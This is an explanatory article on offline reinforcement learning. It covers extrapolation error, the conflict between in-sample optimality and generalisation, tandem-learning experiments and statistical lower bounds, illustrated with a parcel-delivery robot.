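# Optimality and generalisation in offline reinforcement learning

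## What is offline reinforcement learning, and which two aims can conflict in it?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. The record contains situations, the actions that a person or another program took in them, and the rewards that followed. The agent has to work out a rule for acting well from this record, without trying any actions itself. In ordinary (online) reinforcement learning, the agent repeatedly acts, observes the result and adjusts. Older papers call the offline version batch reinforcement learning. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in the widely used tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, preferred the newer name because "batch" has other meanings in machine learning.

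Suppose a company has a year of logs from a robot that carries parcels around an office building. People steered the robot by remote control for part of that year, and a simple hand-written program steered it for the rest. The company now wants to train a better driver from the logs alone.

### The basic definitions

Researchers describe a problem of this kind as a Markov decision process (MDP), written $\mathcal{M} = (S, A, T, d_0, r, \gamma)$:

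- $S$ is the set of states. A state of the robot might consist of its position, its battery charge and the address on the parcel.
- $A$ is the set of actions, such as turning left or driving on at a given speed.
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $d_0(s)$ is the probability that a run (an "episode") starts in state $s$.
- $r(s, a)$ is the reward, a number that scores each step.
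- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, and the usual objective is the policy with the highest expected return:

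$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G], \qquad G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $G$ is the return, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ (counting from 0), and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over episodes in which the agent follows $\pi$.

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for handing over the parcel and 0 for everything else, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If it hands over the parcel on its third action, the return is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If a detour delays the hand-over to the tenth action, the return falls to $0.9^9$, about 0.39, so maximising return here means delivering quickly.

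Most methods in this field go through a Q-function, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[G \,\big|\, \text{first state } s,\ \text{first action } a\big]$$

With an accurate Q-function, choosing well is easy: in each state, take the action with the highest value. The Bellman equation relates the value of one step to the value of the next:

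$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T,\ a' \sim \pi}\left[Q^{\pi}(s', a')\right]$$

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. The hand-over is worth 1, the action before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. For the best possible policy, a maximum replaces the average over next actions:

$$Q^{*}(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\left[\max_{a'} Q^{*}(s', a')\right]$$

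Q-learning, a standard algorithm, turns this last equation into a training procedure. It takes a recorded step, computes the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$ from its current estimates, and moves $Q(s, a)$ towards it. Updating an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping.

In the offline setting, the recorded steps come from a fixed dataset $\mathcal{D} = \{(s_i, a_i, r_i, s'_i)\}$. Whatever chose the actions in it is called the behaviour policy, $\pi_\beta$. For the parcel robot, this policy is a mixture of several people and one program, and it need not have a known formula. The maximum over $a'$ in the target can select actions that are not in the dataset. An online agent that overrates an action will eventually try it and get a poor reward, which corrects the estimate. An offline agent gets no such correction, and the resulting errors in the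 values of unrecorded actions are called extrapolation error.

The values of unrecorded actions come from function approximation. A robot with a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so a table with one entry per state is useless. A parameterised function (usually a neural network) computes the value from the input instead, and it produces an output for any input. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, uses the simplest kind, a weighted sum of features, $Q(s, a) \approx \phi(s, a)^{\top} \theta$. Suppose the features are the remaining distance and whether a door on the route is shut. If every door stood open throughout the logged year, the data don't determine the weight on shut doors, but the function still returns a number for a shut door. This is a failure of coverage, the degree to which the dataset contains the states and actions that a given policy would visit. Che points out that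 the fixed dataset limits how good a policy any algorithm can find, but that some generalisation is still necessary because no dataset contains every combination of state and action.

### Copying the record and improving on it

The simplest way to use the logs is to imitate them. Behavioural cloning fits a policy to the recorded actions by supervised learning and ignores the rewards:

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{(s, a) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\theta}(a \mid s)$$

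Behavioural cloning needs no Q-function or bootstrapping, so it avoids extrapolation error in values, but it copies the bad driving in the dataset along with the good.

Offline reinforcement learning uses the recorded rewards to improve on the recorded behaviour. One recorded run may show a quick way from the loading bay to the lift, and another a quick way from the lift to the mailroom, though no single run contains both. A learner with a good value function can join the two, which Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, calls trajectory stitching. Jeen places offline methods on a continuum from pure imitation of the behaviour policy to full reinforcement learning. Methods closer to full reinforcement learning rely more on answers to what Levine and colleagues call counterfactual queries, questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Improving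 on the recorded behaviour requires answering such questions, because a better policy must act differently in at least some situations.

### Why anyone trains offline

In medicine, agents learn offline because exploring would mean experimenting on patients. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) lists work on fluid doses in sepsis, chemotherapy, ventilation and insulin, all of it from historical records. A typical case is the 2025 OVISS study, which *ABC’S of AI* reviews for clinicians. Its model used patient records to learn when doctors should give vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, to patients in septic shock. The data covered over 14,000 people, and the researchers projected that following the model would have lowered the odds of death by about a fifth (odds ratio 0.81).

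A projection of this kind is an estimate from old data. Of 50 health care studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, three had tested the policy in a prospective human trial, two had used a simulator, and 45 had relied on historical data alone. Their own experiment gives reason to worry about those 45. They trained agents to dose insulin for 30 simulated patients with diabetes. When they averaged the records into blocks of several hours before training, as much of the field does, the standard retrospective estimate was 1.5 to 3 times the return the agents then achieved. With four-hour blocks, every agent did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions it had learned from. The fault lay in how the data were prepared, so the experiment doesn't measure how well offline learning works on sound records. It does show that a policy can have a high return according to the dataset but not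 in use, and that the dataset may not reveal the difference.

Driving produces huge logs, but there is little tolerance for experiments in traffic. In *Beyond Policy Support*, Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) tested a planner in simulation and on real trucks. They turned to offline reinforcement learning because a planner that imitates its demonstrators can inherit their biases and poor decisions. They also note that value estimates become unreliable once the policy moves towards actions that are rare in the logs.

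Robots can often practise safely, but practice is slow, and a skill has to work in many different homes or factories. Offline learning lets one robot reuse data that others have already recorded. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence pretrained a control model offline on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. They then let robots attempt the tasks and trained the model again on the results and on human corrections, which is feedback that a purely offline agent lacks. On some of the hardest tasks, the full procedure more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

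### An unseen action, an unseen state, an unseen building

The parcel robot can go outside its training data in three ways, and researchers often call all three "out of distribution".

The logs contain thousands of passes through the long corridor on the second floor, all at walking pace, so driving through it at full speed is an unseen action in a familiar state. This gap causes trouble even before the robot moves, because the maximum in the Q-learning target is taken over actions that include full speed. Whether an action counts as unseen also depends on how finely one describes the situation. Selim and colleagues show that a manoeuvre can be common in driving logs overall but very rare in combination with what the surrounding cars were doing. Similarly, the robot's logs might contain many left turns but none in front of an oncoming trolley.

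Now suppose that no logged run ever entered a corner behind the ground-floor kitchen. If the robot drifts into it, it faces an unseen state, and every action available there is unseen too. An agent trained on recorded steps meets this problem only in use, when its own choices take it somewhere the behaviour policy did not go. Levine and colleagues illustrate the danger with a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues. Suppose a behavioural cloner is given the correct action in every recorded state and errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the data. Over $H$ steps, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes is $C + H^2 \epsilon$, for a constant $C$. If it can instead collect correct labels in the states it visits itself, the bound falls to $C + H \epsilon$. The square arises because a single mistake can lead to unfamiliar states, where the error rate $\epsilon$ no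 longer applies and the agent may go on erring until the end. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, $H^2 \epsilon$ is 100 mistakes, or one at every step, while $H \epsilon$ is one mistake in total. These are worst cases, and the robot will make fewer mistakes in a building where it can easily recover from them.

Finally, the company buys a second building and sends the robot there. The corridors, doors and lifts are all different, so this is an unseen environment. More logs from the first building would do little to prepare the robot for it, even if they thoroughly covered the fast drives and the kitchen corner.

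### Contextual MDPs and the generalisation gap

Researchers use a contextual MDP to treat several buildings as one problem. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, defined it as a tuple $(C, S, A, \mathcal{M}(c))$, in which each context $c$ in the set $C$ has its own MDP, with its own transition probabilities, rewards and starting states. All of these MDPs share the states $S$ and the actions $A$. In one of their examples, the blood sugar dynamics of people with diabetes depend on age and gender. The context stays fixed for a whole episode, so a patient stays in the same age group throughout a treatment and the robot stays in the same building.

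One can also make the context part of the state, as *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) does. A new building then formally consists of new states. A separate term for context is still useful because a new context can change the dynamics and rewards everywhere at once, while the kitchen corner belongs to a building whose floors and doors the logs cover.

For a test, the contexts divide into a training set $C_{\text{train}}$ and a test set $C_{\text{test}}$. Zero-shot generalisation is performance in the test contexts with no further training there. *Procgen*, a suite of video games with automatically generated levels, is a common testing ground: an agent trains on 200 levels of a game and then plays levels from the full range. Writing $R(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C'})$ for the expected return of a policy over the contexts in $C'$, *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation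 in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the generalisation gap as

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{train}}}) - R(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}})$$

A small generalisation gap can be misleading, because a policy that acts at random does equally badly everywhere and has a gap near zero. The survey therefore recommends looking at test performance first and using the gap as a supplement. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured how much this matters by running a random policy on the same levels as trained agents. In the game *heist*, agents scored 2.88 on new levels and random play scored 3.15, a difference within the noise. Longer training raised the agents' score on the training levels to 6.94, well above the 3.54 of random play there, but didn't change their score on new levels. Keshari's agents learned online, so these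 results don't test offline methods, but they show that better training performance doesn't always improve performance in new environments.

### Two aims

A company that trains its robot from logs wants the highest return that the data can support. If the policy may use only the actions recorded in each state, the best possible choice is the in-sample optimal policy. The company also wants the robot to behave well in situations that the logs don't cover.

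The parcel robot illustrates how pursuing the first aim might harm the second. One policy finds the mailroom by reading the signs on the doors. Another heads for the blue door, because the mailroom in this building has one. If both deliver on the third action, both earn 0.81, so return on the data gives no reason to prefer either. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) makes the general point that a policy that maximises average reward in the training environments need not maximise it over all the environments that matter. When policies tie like this, maximising return does no harm by itself, but it leaves the choice between them to chance. A designer could favour the sign-reader without giving up any return on the data.

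But suppose that reading a sign takes one extra step. The sign-reader now earns $0.9^3$, about 0.73, while the other policy still earns 0.81. An agent tuned for return will therefore learn to look for blue doors, and in the second building it will deliver parcels to the wrong room. The two aims now conflict, unless the agent can recognise that it is in a different building and start reading signs. Logs from a single building give it no reason to learn that. Large networks can learn worse shortcuts. *Bad Habits* (2023) cites experiments by Zhang and colleagues from 2018 in which networks memorised the best action for each observation, even after training on many generated environments.

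Caution about actions that the data covers poorly can also conflict with generalisation. Methods that guard against extrapolation error usually assign such actions low values or keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, an approach known as pessimism. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that learn a simulator from the data, argues that excessive pessimism improves robustness but weakens generalisation. *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) finds that a limited amount of generalisation beyond the recorded actions can be trusted under certain conditions and improves performance. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) finds that offline methods did worse than online ones in new environments.

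Together, these findings do not establish that caution about unseen actions makes offline agents fail in new buildings, because the result of Mao and colleagues concerns actions and that of Mediratta and colleagues concerns environments. Weltevrede and colleagues consider it unsettled whether the case for milder pessimism extends to new environments, and they argue that the amount of pessimism is the wrong thing to look at.

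## Why do value estimates go wrong where data are thin?

Pessimism addresses a fault in Q-learning on a fixed dataset. The fault arises from three ordinary parts of the algorithm: the network that gives a value for any action, the maximum in the target, and bootstrapping. A short stretch of the parcel robot's route shows how they combine.

### One overrated action

The robot turns into the long corridor, drives along it at walking pace and hands over the parcel. With a discount factor of 0.9, these three actions have true values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The logs contain many examples of all three, but none of the robot driving through the corridor at full speed. Suppose that at full speed the robot would hit a wall and deliver nothing, so the true value of this action is 0.

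Q-learning can then go wrong in four steps:

1. The network outputs a value for full speed, as it does for any input. Suppose the output is 1.3, which is more than any run can earn.
2. To update the value of turning into the corridor, the algorithm looks for the best next action. Full speed at 1.3 beats walking pace at 0.9.
3. The target for the turn becomes $0.9 \times 1.3 = 1.17$ instead of 0.81. The value of a common, well-recorded action is now wrong too.
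4. The action before the turn gets a target of $0.9 \times 1.17$, about 1.05, instead of 0.73. The error continues back towards the loading bay in the same way.

The dataset doesn't record what happens at full speed in this corridor, so no update compares the 1.3 with a real result. Once in use, the robot picks full speed because it has the highest estimated value, and drives into the wall.

Online, the robot would hit the wall, record a reward of 0 and lower its estimates for full speed, then for the turn and everything before it. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) point out in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that overestimation can even help an online agent by encouraging it to try actions it knows little about. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the offline problem as a combination of two difficulties. Choosing the action with the highest estimated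 value favours overestimates in any setting, and offline that action may also lie outside the data.

Underestimating the value of an unrecorded action distorts the targets less than overestimating it, because the maximum doesn't select the low estimate. The agent may miss a good action, but the error doesn't spread to other estimates.

### How large the error can become

The network doesn't need a general tendency to overrate actions for this to happen. Suppose that ten actions in a state are equally good, and that each estimate has an independent error from a standard normal distribution. Each error is zero on average, but the largest of the ten is not:

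$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i \le 10} \varepsilon_i\right] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 10\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{9}\,dx \approx 1.54$$

Here $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. With 100 actions, the figure rises to about 2.5. It falls when one action is clearly better than the rest, since that action is then usually selected because of its higher true value rather than an error in its estimate.

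Thin data make the problem worse because the errors are no longer equal in size. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that estimates are most uncertain for unfamiliar actions, so these actions tend to bring the largest errors into the targets. Suppose that nine of the ten actions are well recorded and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, while one is unrecorded and its error has a standard deviation of 1. The unrecorded action now has the highest estimate about 44% of the time, although it is no better than the others.

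Bootstrapping then adds these errors up. Suppose that each backup (each update towards a bootstrapped target) adds a constant upward bias $e$ to the value of the next state, on top of the bias $b$ already there. The target discounts both, so the new bias is $\gamma(b + e)$. Repeated updates settle where the bias no longer changes:

$$b = \gamma(b + e) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b = \frac{\gamma e}{1 - \gamma}$$

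For a discount factor of 0.99, this is $99e$. Ten estimates with a standard deviation of 0.1 give $e = 0.154$, which grows to about 15. If every episode ends after 100 steps, the sum is only about $63e$. The calculation treats $e$ as fixed, but in a real network $e$ can rise as the values rise.

### The experiments that named extrapolation error

Fujimoto and colleagues, who introduced the term extrapolation error, attribute it to three related causes:

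- **Absent data.** With few examples near an action, its estimate can be arbitrarily bad.
- **Model bias.** When outcomes are random, a finite dataset gives the wrong frequencies for what happens next, even after recorded actions.
- **Training mismatch.** Training weights each action by how often it appears in the dataset, so the network may be inaccurate on actions that the new policy takes often and the dataset contains rarely.

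For a problem with finitely many states, they derive the error exactly. Let $p_M$ be the true transition probabilities and $p_{\mathcal{B}}$ the frequencies in the dataset, and let $Q^{\pi}_{\mathcal{B}}$ be the value that the dataset implies for policy $\pi$. The error $\epsilon = Q^{\pi} - Q^{\pi}_{\mathcal{B}}$ then satisfies

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big(p_M - p_{\mathcal{B}}\big)(s' \mid s,a)\Big[r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^{\pi}_{\mathcal{B}}(s',a')\Big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} p_M(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, \epsilon(s',a')$$

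The first term is the mismatch at the current step, weighted by the relevant values, and the second is the discounted error from later steps. If outcomes are not random, one recorded example of each action the policy takes along its path is enough to make the total error zero.

Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and an algorithm called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Hopper's actions are continuous, so the algorithm can't check every action to find the maximum. Instead, DDPG trains a second network, the actor, to output whatever action the Q-function rates highest. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a new DDPG agent, without any interaction, on each of three datasets:

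- **Final buffer:** everything that another DDPG agent had experienced over a million steps of training, with a lot of random noise in its actions to make the data diverse.
- **Concurrent:** the experience of a second agent that was learning at the same time. Both agents trained on the same data.
- **Imitation:** a million steps from an agent that had already finished training.

In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had gathered the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. This happened even with expert data, where the agent soon preferred actions that the expert never took because nothing in the dataset lowered its value estimates for them. In the concurrent experiment, the offline agent did worse in every trial.

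Fujimoto and colleagues also built an algorithm, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), that considers only actions resembling the recorded ones. Its value estimates stayed stable on the same datasets, which supports their explanation.

They also give a two-state example in which the same fault appears without a neural network. In state $s_0$, action $a_1$ earns 1 and leads to $s_1$. In $s_1$, action $a_0$ earns nothing and leads back to $s_0$. Alternating between these actions is optimal, and the dataset contains one example of each step. A method that estimates values from similar examples has only one example of $a_1$, so it gives $a_1$ the same value in both states. With a discount factor of 0.9, that value is $1/(1 - 0.9^2)$, about 5.3, against 4.7 for $a_0$. Both values are correct for the recorded steps, but the agent chooses $a_1$ everywhere, including in $s_1$, where $a_1$ earns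 nothing.

The targets in this example used only recorded actions, so the error comes entirely from generalising from one state to the other. If the targets also use the generalised values, the estimate for $a_1$ rises to $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$, as though the agent could collect the reward at every step.

### Learning from another agent's experience

The concurrent experiment is puzzling because the data were evidently good enough for one of the two agents. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) turns this experiment into a general method called tandem learning. The idea came from a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein, who coupled the movements of two young animals so that both received the same visual input. Only the animal that controlled the movement developed adequate vision.

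In the tandem version, an active agent plays a video game and learns as usual. A passive agent starts from different random weights and trains on the same batches in the same order, but its play never enters the data. Both use Double DQN, a form of Q-learning that partly corrects for overestimation by having one network pick the next action and a delayed copy supply that action's value. A full run lasts 200 million steps.

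Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately. After 100 million steps, the active and passive agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average, even though those states came from their shared data. Their value estimates were similar for the actions the active agent usually took and differed more for the others. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and the error grew during training.

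Ostrovski and colleagues then tested whether bootstrapping was to blame. They replaced the passive agent's targets with those of the active agent:

$$r + \gamma\, \bar{Q}_{A}\big(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q_{A}(s', a')\big)$$

The subscript $A$ marks the active agent's networks, and the bar marks the delayed copy. Both agents now trained towards the same target values, which were good enough for the active agent to learn to play. The passive agent stopped overestimating action values relative to the active agent, but its performance improved only a little, and it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games.

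A second set of experiments removed the difference in starting weights. The researchers trained an agent for part of a run, froze it, and made a copy with the same weights. The frozen agent kept playing, and the copy trained on its data. Although the copy began as a good player and learned from a policy identical to its starting one, its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.

The collapse persisted even when the copy stopped using Q-learning. In one variant, it learned to predict the returns that the frozen agent received, a task that involves no maximum or bootstrapping. Its predictions became accurate for the data, but a policy that chose the action with the highest prediction still failed. A network that began this prediction task from fresh weights never played better than chance.

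Ostrovski and colleagues propose that these errors come from over-generalisation. A good player nearly always takes the same action in a given situation, so training fixes the value of that action but does little to constrain the values of the others, which shift whenever the network's shared weights change. The policy depends only on which value is highest, so a slight overestimate of one rare action is enough to change what the agent does. Bootstrapping can amplify the overestimate, but the agent can fail even without bootstrapping.

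If this is right, the gap should depend on how much the data constrain the rarer actions and on how freely the network can generalise. Most of their further tests fit that prediction:

| Change to the tandem set-up | Result for the passive agent |
| --- | --- |
| The active agent takes more random actions | Performs closer to the active agent |
| The game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one | No substantial change, as the data gain no new actions |
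| The passive agent makes more updates on the same data | Performs worse |
| 10–20% of the training data come from the passive agent's own play | Gap shrinks substantially |
| Half of the training data come from its own play | Gap disappears |
| Only the last layer of the network learns passively | Performs as well as the active agent |
| Both networks are wider (simple control tasks) | Gap tends to shrink |
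| Both networks are deeper (simple control tasks) | Gap tends to grow |

The result for depth is the least well explained. Ostrovski and colleagues speculate that deeper networks favour simpler functions and so generalise too broadly.

These experiments show that an agent can train towards correct targets and still fail when it acts on its value estimates for actions outside the data. They don't show that every large dataset leads to the same failure. The passive agents had no offline safeguards, and they normally drew on only the latest million steps of play. Ostrovski and colleagues contrast this with strong offline results by Agarwal and colleagues, who used all 200 million steps of a training run. Larger buffers also helped the passive agents somewhat. The conjecture by Ostrovski and colleagues that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution therefore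 goes well beyond what they tested. Narrow data also cause trouble for specialised methods. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that the offline algorithms of the time failed to outperform the behaviour policy when a single policy had produced the data.

### How backups and generalisation feed each other

Bootstrapping and over-generalisation can each make the other worse, so they are not really rival explanations. Ma, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Reining Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Representation Distinction*, describe the interaction as a backup-generalisation cycle. Backups directly change only the values of recorded actions. These changes spread to unrecorded actions through the network's shared weights. The values of unrecorded actions then enter the next targets, which change the recorded values again.

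The strength of the spread has a simple approximate formula. Suppose that an update moves the estimate for a recorded pair $(s,a)$ towards a target $y$, with a small learning rate $\eta$. The estimate for any other pair $(\bar{s}, \bar{a})$ then changes as follows:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(\bar{s},\bar{a}) \approx Q(\bar{s},\bar{a}) + \eta\, k\,\big[y - Q(s,a)\big], \qquad k = \nabla Q(\bar{s},\bar{a})^{\top}\, \nabla Q(s,a)$$

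The gradients $\nabla Q$ are taken with respect to the network's weights. If they point in similar directions for the two pairs, $k$ is large and the second estimate moves with the first, but if they are at right angles, $k$ is zero and the second estimate does not change. In a table with a separate entry for each pair, $k$ is always zero between different pairs.

A small calculation shows what the cycle can do. Suppose that a recorded action earns 1 and leads to a state in which the current policy picks an unrecorded action worth nothing. Both estimates start at 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Let $\kappa$ be the distance that the unrecorded estimate moves for each unit that the recorded one moves. Training settles when the recorded estimate $q$ equals its own target:

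$$q = 1 + 0.9\,\kappa q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9\,\kappa}$$

The reward in the data is correct in every case. The true value is 1, and training reaches it if $\kappa = 0$. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the estimate settles at about 1.8. With $\kappa = 1$, it settles at 10, as in the two-state example. If $\kappa$ is above about 1.1, each update raises the target by more than it raises the estimate, and the values grow without limit.

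Ma and colleagues argue that most offline methods control the targets and neglect the generalisation that makes the targets wrong. Their own method, representation distinction, acts on the features $\Phi(s,a)$ in the last hidden layer of the network. It adds a penalty

$$L_1 = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left|\Phi(s,\pi(s))^{\top}\, \Phi(s,a)\right|$$

which pushes the features of recorded actions and the features of the policy's own choices towards right angles. This is a cheap substitute for reducing $k$ itself, which would require comparing gradients for the whole network.

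The penalty becomes harmful if the policy starts to resemble the data, because it then forces the network to treat nearly identical actions as unrelated. The method therefore gradually shifts to a second penalty, which separates the policy's actions from actions that a helper network picks for their lower values.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. They added it to an algorithm that trains several Q-functions and avoids actions on which those functions disagree. On one Hopper dataset, the average score rose from 41.9 to 103.0, and the standard deviation fell from 50.5 to 0.8. On a dataset for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the score stayed at 66.8. The largest gains came where the original algorithm was unstable, which fits the idea of a runaway cycle.

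DR3 and layer normalisation, two existing techniques that also restrain generalisation, did about as well on some of the datasets. The results are therefore better evidence for restraining generalisation than for this particular method. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that their penalty doesn't necessarily prevent overestimation and isn't enough to turn a standard online algorithm into a leading offline one. The aim is to limit generalisation rather than remove it. Mao and colleagues, who give a similar account of the cycle, consider methods that remove it too conservative when the best actions are missing from the data.

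### A limit that applies to every algorithm

The faults described so far belong to particular algorithms and networks, so better data and a better choice of functions might seem to be a complete cure. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, proved that this is not so in general. Their theorem concerns two conditions:

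- **Concentrability** is a strong form of coverage. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the data and $\nu$ any distribution of states and actions that some policy can produce at some step. Concentrability requires $\nu(s,a)/\mu(s,a) \le C$ for every such $\nu$ and every pair. With $C = 16$, each pair's share of the data is at least a sixteenth of the largest share that any policy could give it at any step.
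- **Realisability** means that the set of candidate value functions $\mathcal{F}$ contains the true one, $Q^*$.

Learning is sample-efficient if the data needed grow only polynomially with the required accuracy, the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, the constant $C$ and the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. The data needed must not depend on the number of states $S$, which is enormous in realistic problems. Foster and colleagues constructed problems with two actions, $C \le 16$ and only two candidate functions, one of which gives the correct values for every policy. Even so, any algorithm needs at least on the order of $S^{1/3}$ samples to be sure of finding a near-optimal policy. This confirmed a conjecture Chen and Jiang made in 2019.

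The construction resembles a building with a huge number of rooms. The agent makes a single choice, at the start, between a known, safe payoff and a random room from a hidden set of reachable rooms. From there it reaches either outcome X, which pays 1 at each step from then on, or outcome Y, which pays nothing. The safe payoff is worth as much as a 3/8 chance of X, so the agent only has to find out whether the second action gives a better chance than that.

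The dataset, however, also contains steps from rooms that no policy can reach. These lead to Y or to a third outcome, Z, and the dataset never contains the payoff of Z. The numbers make two opposite cases look the same:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of rooms that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from a reachable room | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from an unreachable room | 3/4 | 1/2 |
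| Share of all recorded room exits to X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of all recorded room exits to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Share of all recorded room exits to Y | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Better first action | Safe payoff | Random room |

The candidate functions don't help to tell the rooms apart, because the payoff of Z is set so that reachable and unreachable rooms have equal value. Only repeated records of the same room are useful. Two exits from one randomly chosen room both lead to X with probability 1/32 in the first case and 1/16 in the second. But with a million rooms and a few hundred records, hardly any room appears twice, even though each has its fair share of the data.

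An online agent could easily solve this problem by taking the second action repeatedly and counting how often it reached X. The number of attempts needed would not depend on the number of rooms, so the difference between online and offline data requirements can be arbitrarily large.

Foster and colleagues call the presence of such misleading states over-coverage. Che compares it to training a cleaning robot on records of it sitting on a shelf that it could never reach by itself. In a second theorem, Foster and colleagues prove that the problem can remain even when the data come from a mixture of real policies, and so include only reachable states. In their construction, the dataset contains disproportionately many of the misleading states, and the amount of data needed grows either polynomially with the number of states or exponentially with $C$ or the effective horizon.

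Both theorems treat the data as separate steps, but complete trajectories contain more information. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári, 2024) proves that trajectories can be enough to find a near-optimal policy if concentrability holds and every policy's value function is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. For episodes of $H$ steps and an error of at most $\varepsilon$, about $C^4 H^7 d^4 / \varepsilon^2$ trajectories then suffice, up to logarithmic factors, however many states there are. It is still unknown whether this learning can be done computationally efficiently.

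Complete trajectories don't help in every case. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*, Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) studied how to estimate the performance of a given policy, assuming only that the candidate functions include that policy's value function. They found problems in which the data needed grow exponentially with episode length, even with complete trajectories and good coverage. This is compatible with the result of Tkachuk and colleagues, who assume much more about the value functions. All of these lower bounds describe worst cases, and a company's logs may be far easier to learn from. But the bounds do rule out any general guarantee based only on good coverage and a suitable network.

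## What is the best behaviour a dataset can support, and how is it found?

No algorithm can reliably estimate the value of actions that the dataset does not contain, so many offline methods aim for the in-sample optimal policy, which is the best policy that uses only the actions recorded in each state. This policy can be much better than any behaviour in the dataset.

### Joining two recorded runs

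Suppose the parcel robot's logs contain two runs that cross at the lift. The discount factor is 0.9, and the only reward is 1 for the hand-over, the last action of each run.

| | Actions from loading bay to lift | Actions from lift to hand-over | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run 1 | 2 | 7 | $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$ |
| Run 2 | 6 | 3 | $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$ |
| Start of run 1, end of run 2 | 2 | 3 | $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ |

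Nobody ever drove the route in the last row, but the logs contain every action on it, in the state where the robot would take it. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, define the value function of the in-sample optimal policy by restricting the maximum in the Bellman equation:

$$Q^{*}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\Big[\max_{a' :\, \pi_\beta(a' \mid s') > 0} Q^{*}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',a')\Big]$$

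From the lift, the quick route is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and the slow route $0.9^6$, about 0.53, so the maximum is 0.81. The first action of run 1, two steps earlier, is therefore worth $0.9^2 \times 0.81$, about 0.66, even though run 1 itself earned only 0.43. The value of the better ending carries over from one run to the other through the state they share, which is how trajectory stitching works in a value function. A behavioural cloner would choose at random at both forks and earn about 0.45 on average.

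Learning the value of the behaviour policy and improving on it once takes less computation. This also joins the two runs here, but it undervalues the combined route. It values the lift at 0.67, the average over the two routes onward, so the first action of run 1 gets 0.54 instead of 0.66. Suppose the logs also show the robot leaving a parcel at reception straight away for a reward of 0.6. The one-step method then chooses reception, while the in-sample optimal policy goes to the lift.

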